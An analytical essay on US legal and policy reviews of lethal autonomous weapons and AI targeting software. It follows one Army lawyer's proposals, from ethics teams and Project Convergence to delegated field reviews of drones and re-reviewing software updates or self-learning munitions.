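Meier wrote three book chapters on these subjects while working for the Army. The earliest, "The Strategic Implications of Lethal Autonomous Weapons", is the last chapter listed in the contents of Ohlin's *Research Handbook on Remote Warfare* (2017). Its subject goes beyond what a lawyer can settle by examining one weapon. Brenneke (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Their Compatibility with International Humanitarian Law*, cites ten pages of it in a note that then mentions warnings that such weapons could make states more willing to go to war. The citation does not establish what Meier thought of those warnings. Hall, who favoured developing autonomous systems, accepted that the United States might become more willing to use force if fewer of its own troops were at risk, an effect a munition could have even if it passed every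 test in the example.

The second chapter, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Meier, 2018), appeared in *Complex Battlespaces*, a volume in the Lieber Institute's series on the law of war. According to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Volume 1*, the full title asks whether LAWS are "the End of the World as We Know It", a play on an R.E.M. song. The chapter's abstract lists its topics as the meaning of autonomy, how the Pentagon might use autonomous systems, the applicable law and the review process. The abstract contrasts groups that want a ban with people who expect technology to keep making weapons "more discriminate", but does not take a side.

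In Sanremo, Meier had been closer to the second group. He cited homing munitions, which let a force hit military objectives more precisely and with less risk to nearby civilians. This benefit is real, but it supports the case for LAWS less than it might seem to, because with most homing munitions a person has already picked the target and the technology helps the weapon reach it. The loitering munition in the example must also pick the target, and if it picks wrongly, greater accuracy only makes it more likely to hit the wrong target.

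The third chapter is about the principle of distinction, and its title raises the possibility of "a further blurring of the lines between combatants and civilians". It appeared in *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Law of Armed Conflict*, edited by Ronald Alcala and Eric Talbot Jensen and published by Oxford University Press in September 2019, according to Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Volume 2* (2019). The abstract, in Lieber Institute's *Volume 2 Chapter Abstracts*, describes drones, LAWS and cyber capabilities as already beginning to test the principle, and raises the question of whether it needs rethinking.

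Blurring of that kind is a different problem from poor recognition. A better camera will help a munition tell a tank from a tractor, but it will not settle whether a civilian who repairs military drones has become a lawful target, because lawyers disagree about when such work counts as taking part in the fighting. This difficulty seldom arises with armoured vehicles, since few civilians drive them, so a reviewer should be much more cautious about a weapon that selects individual people.

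*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that critics of autonomous weapons define them too broadly and misunderstand the principle of distinction, which forbids making civilians "the object of attack". On that reading, a commander who took proper care would not necessarily break the rule if a munition hit civilians by mistake. This seems right up to a point, since the law does not expect soldiers to be infallible either. But a commander who launches a munition with a known error rate over a crowded road can hardly call the resulting harm an accident.

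The rule affects a weapon's designers most directly in cases of doubt. In 2023 the Defense Department revised its Law of War Manual to say that attackers must presume people and objects to be protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. Meier approved of the revision in a post that Articles of War lists under his name, "A Welcome Change to the Presumption of Civilian Status". The presumption doesn't specify a percentage, but recognition software usually works with one. If the munition's software rates a vehicle as 70% likely to be a tank, whether the drone attacks depends on a threshold that somebody chose. With a higher threshold, the drone will hit fewer buses by mistake but miss more tanks. Unless the reviewer asks about the threshold, the engineers may decide by themselves how much doubt the law allows.

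## AI targeting software and cheap drones: Meier's revisions from 2022

In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI. As Human Rights Watch noted in a 2023 analysis, they commit the department to minimising unintended bias and to being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. A department strategy of June 2022 raised the question whether legal reviews of weapons could help put the principles into practice. Meier, who was still reviewing weapons for the Army, took up the question that December in the post on Articles of War. He thought that lawyers could play a part but that their review could not be the main check.

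One reason was that reviews come at fixed points and often late, so a lawyer who had to certify a weapon's ethics would be completing a formality after the engineers had made their choices. Another was that lawyers are not ethicists. They are trained to determine whether a weapon complies with the law, not whether its software is biased.

Meier suggested that the department form an AI ethics team of senior policy officials, technologists, lawyers and ethicists. Its membership would resemble that of the comprehensive review he had described in 2016, with ethicists in place of the operational experts, but it would guide developers across the department rather than approve or reject particular weapons. Meier mentioned that Twitter had such a team until Elon Musk fired it. The example also shows the weakness of the idea, because leaders can easily dismiss an advisory team.

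### Software that finds targets but is not a weapon

Meier gave most weight to a third reason, that much military AI is not a "weapon" and so never reaches the reviewing lawyer. He illustrated it with Project Convergence, a series of Army demonstrations that began in 2020 and used three linked systems. TITAN, a portable ground station, combines data from satellites and other sensors. Prometheus uses an AI algorithm to help identify targets in that data and sends their coordinates to FIRESTORM, which uses the locations and capabilities of the Army's weapons to match them to the targets. A commander then receives the possible pairings and decides whether to attack.

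Together the three systems cut the time between receiving sensor data and choosing a weapon from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. In 2020 FIRESTORM found six ways to attack a particular target. A year later, with a better algorithm and more sensors and weapons on the network, it found 21. None of the three systems required a weapons review, because none selects or attacks a target on its own.

That is a reasonable reading of American policy, but it relies heavily on the commander's decision. The commander chooses among 21 options, but software produced that list and helped identify the object. If the machines need only 20 seconds, the person becomes the slowest part of the process and will probably be pressured to hurry. Only an autonomous drone would get a review, even though a bad identification by Prometheus could kill the same people as one by the drone.

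Directive 3000.09 does not fill the gap because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Meier raised the possibility of extending legal reviews to software that informs targeting decisions, but thought this might be unworkable or too burdensome.

The gap looked more serious after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, Palantir's targeting software, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds, but many teams presumably worked at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target.

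One American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause is disputed. Newsweek described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. In June, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, also attributed the strike to reportedly outdated data, which had labelled the school a military facility. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

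If old data was the cause, the three legal questions would not have revealed the problem, whether or not lawyers asked them about Maven. A comprehensive review of targeting software might have done better. Technical reviewers could, for example, require a date on every target entry and a new check of any site left unchecked for a year, but they could not ensure that hurried staff acted on a warning about old data.

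A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Meier would probably agree, since he also leaves the decision to attack with the commander. This is a sound view of who is to blame, but it is less helpful as a safeguard because blame is assigned only after a strike.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that software which selects targets and directs drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon system, and so come under the rules for weapons. It also notes that the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme, with the status of a major long-term system, in March 2026. But CSIS's proposed definition applies only where no operator intervenes further. FIRESTORM would fall outside it as long as a commander approves each attack, as would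 any version of Maven that worked the same way.

Conn, Assaad and Tessier avoid this difficulty in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (2025). They warn that decision-support systems may escape regulation because a human is formally in charge, even though these systems may lead to many more civilian deaths. They propose assessing each autonomous capability, such as facial recognition, in any system that uses it. Developers would record its known risks, its testing, the training its users need and who is responsible at each stage. For facial recognition, testers would have to ask whether the system can detect that a person is wounded or surrendering.

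This approach suits targeting software much better, because it applies whether or not the software counts as a "weapon". But a record does not stop anyone from fielding a bad system, so someone would still need the power to reject it. Meier's worry about the burden also has some merit, since maps and weather forecasts inform targeting too. The Pentagon could limit reviews to software that nominates or ranks targets, which would include Prometheus but exclude maps and weather forecasts.

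### Reviews near the front line

Meier's next revision concerned much simpler technology. On 10 July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in the Department of Defense memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders military to ‘unleash’ use of small drones in new memo* (2025) reported that every Army squad was to have small one-way attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026, and that troops could modify drones in the field. The military would treat small drones as consumables, like ammunition. The Army was already looking for companies that could supply up to 10,000 of them within a year, at under $2,000 each.

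Meier, by then retired from the Army, responded in August with the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025). He supported the memorandum's aim and took Ukraine as his model. Ukraine had operated more than 300 types of drone, and its soldiers were fitting them with hand grenades, anti-tank weapons, cluster munitions and warheads for destroying buildings. He repeated his 2022 verdict that the American review process "has worked very well", but this time added "until now". He warned that new weapons could reach the battlefield without any review if units bought and altered their own drones.

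A senior lawyer in each service currently conducts reviews centrally. Meier's main proposal was to delegate them to judge advocates at the tactical and operational levels, with help from the central reviewers to keep the results consistent. He presented this as a way to make reviews "enabling" and not a hindrance.

This should work for many improvised weapons. Suppose a soldier fills a 3D-printed plastic case with explosive and hangs it under a drone that a pilot steers by camera. A lawyer can inspect the case and see that the plastic may violate the CCW's rule on undetectable fragments, and can watch a few test flights to see whether the bomb lands where the pilot aims it. A person still picks each target, so nobody has to measure how well software tells a tank from a bus.

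An autonomous drone is much harder to review in this way, and Meier's post does not discuss it separately. The loitering munition in the earlier example would need tens of thousands of trials without a failure before an army could trust it over a busy road. A brigade lawyer has no test range, software engineers or simulator, so they would have to rely on results from the manufacturer or headquarters. Meier had in mind help from other lawyers, who could explain the legal standard but could not supply the missing data.

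The supply of data is uncertain. The June 2026 presidential memorandum called for standard testing methods and, if Congress pays for it, a national-security test range for AI. But Liang reported that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. The Senate committee's bill would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions.

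Delegation also brings the reviewer closer to the commander who wants the weapon. The lawyer will know how the unit intends to use it, but will find it harder to say no. Two serving Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, proposed a more cautious version of delegation in their November 2025 post on Articles of War. They agreed that the central office was a "single point of failure" that could not keep up with battlefield innovation. In one of their options, unit lawyers would write preliminary reviews and send them up the legal chain for final approval, with more delegation during combat. In another, the central office would review a basic design, and lawyers at theatre level would review changes to it.

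The second option seems the best fit for autonomous weapons. Headquarters could test the loitering munition properly and set limits on its use. A theatre lawyer could then approve a new launcher or battery without sending the file to Washington, but new recognition software would go back to headquarters, which has the simulator.

In March 2026 Hegseth ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of military legal offices, which he called bloated and duplicative (Olay, 2026, *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations*). The review could put more lawyers in the field, or it could reduce the number of specialists Meier expected to help them. Under a November memorandum on weapons for shooting down drones, the Pentagon's components were to forward completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently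 unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Central lawyers would at least see what others had approved. Officials were also to record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction", which may put pressure on a lawyer who needs another week for tests.

### When a change makes a new weapon

Meier also proposed a procedure for reviewing modified weapons. He wrote that not every change would need a new review, but that after a significant change the reviewer should consider whether to conduct one. He did not define "significant".

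A rule of this kind already exists for Army weapons. McKee and Colclough explain on Articles of War that the original legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects. But the Army lacks a quick way to apply the rule and has no agreed way to distinguish large changes from small ones.

Their example shows how hard it is to draw the line for software. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon stops recognising them. Engineers retrain the software on pictures of tanks with tyres and send out an update, perhaps within hours. The change looks minor because the weapon has the same warhead, mission and kind of target as before. But retraining can also alter how the software classifies other things, and any trials the weapon passed before the update tested only the old version. A munition that now identifies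 a tank half-hidden by tyres as a target might also identify a farm lorry loaded with tyres as one.

American policy sets different thresholds for different checks. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon must be tested again after any change to how it operates, including one that results from machine learning. The legal opinion remains valid unless the weapon's use or effects change substantially. The weapon may also have to go back to the senior officials under the directive's rule on modifications, which covers enemy countermeasures such as tyres on tanks. An update written in an afternoon could need the officials' approval twice if they had approved the weapon only against undisguised tanks, but it might need no new approval if they had allowed for disguises from the start.

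*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the directive's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, also covers ordinary weapons that someone modifies to become autonomous. If a soldier loads target-selection software onto a piloted drone, the modified drone may therefore need approval from top Pentagon officials. Delegating the legal review, as Meier proposed, would not remove that requirement.

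A sensible threshold for reviewing software again would depend on what an update does, not on how much code it changes. Engineers could keep a large library of recorded images, including buses, ambulances and tractors, and test every update on it. If the new version attacked no more civilian objects than the old one, the existing legal opinion could stand. If it attacked more, or if the library had nothing resembling the new conditions, a lawyer would have to review it again. A computer can run the test in hours, and a lawyer near the front could read the result. Like the original tests, this method would miss dangers that nobody had thought to include.

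Weapons that continue to learn after an army fields them pose a harder problem, because no engineer decides when the update happens. A munition might learn to aim slightly ahead of moving tanks, which would help it hit them without putting anyone else at greater risk. But it might also learn to attack on a partial glimpse, which would destroy more tanks but endanger buses. The second change would alter the facts the lawyer relied on, even though the munition's goal stayed the same.

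Many lawyers who have studied the problem favour repeated reviews during a weapon's service. But a review is supposed to come before use, and a munition that learned something wrong could act on it for weeks before the next review. Each review would therefore have to cover both what the weapon does now and everything it could plausibly learn before the following one. That is feasible only if designers tightly restrict the learning, for instance by fixing the level of confidence the software needs before it attacks. Review is harder still if a thousand munitions learn separately, because each could come to behave slightly differently.

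Meier's 2016 article had called for safeguards that would make a malfunctioning weapon stop and seek instructions from its operator. Those safeguards would help less here, because a munition that has learned to attack too readily may not detect a fault. Read strictly, the American rule on retesting would require new tests every time a weapon learned something, which would prevent almost all learning in combat. That seems right for now for weapons that choose their own targets. An army could still collect the data from each flight, retrain the software at home and test a single new version before sending it to every unit.

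### The record of senior reviews

It is difficult to judge how well any of this works in practice, because little is public about the senior review under Directive 3000.09, the most demanding check the United States has. Human Rights Watch found no weapon known to have gone through this review as of 2019, seven years after the policy began. It cited a Pentagon spokesperson, who said that year that no weapon had been required to undergo one. In January 2023 an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons.

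The Pentagon's approval process had apparently never handled a case by 2019, but that does not show that the Pentagon evaded its own rules. Many weapons are exempt, and the United States was not known to be developing the kind that needs approval. Militaries can also keep a weapon out of that category by how they use it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an Anduril drone that could plausibly carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to strike. Still, without any cases, nobody could point to a dangerous weapon that the approval process had stopped.

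In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing LAWS or already had them. In July Just Security wrote that it knew of no reports that American forces had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also of no direct denial from the Pentagon.

A law Congress passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report every year until 2029 on which autonomous weapons senior officials have approved, which they did not approve, which are under review and which received a waiver (DefenseScoop, 2024). A later law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, extends those reports to legal reviews. It also gives the Pentagon 30 days to notify the defence committees of any waiver, including the reasons for it and its expected duration. These notices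 must be unclassified, but the Pentagon may put details in a classified annex, and the section does not require anyone to publish the notices. According to Liang, the Senate committee's 2026 bill would add a central record of failures and near misses, which could finally show reviewers how the weapons they approved behave in use.
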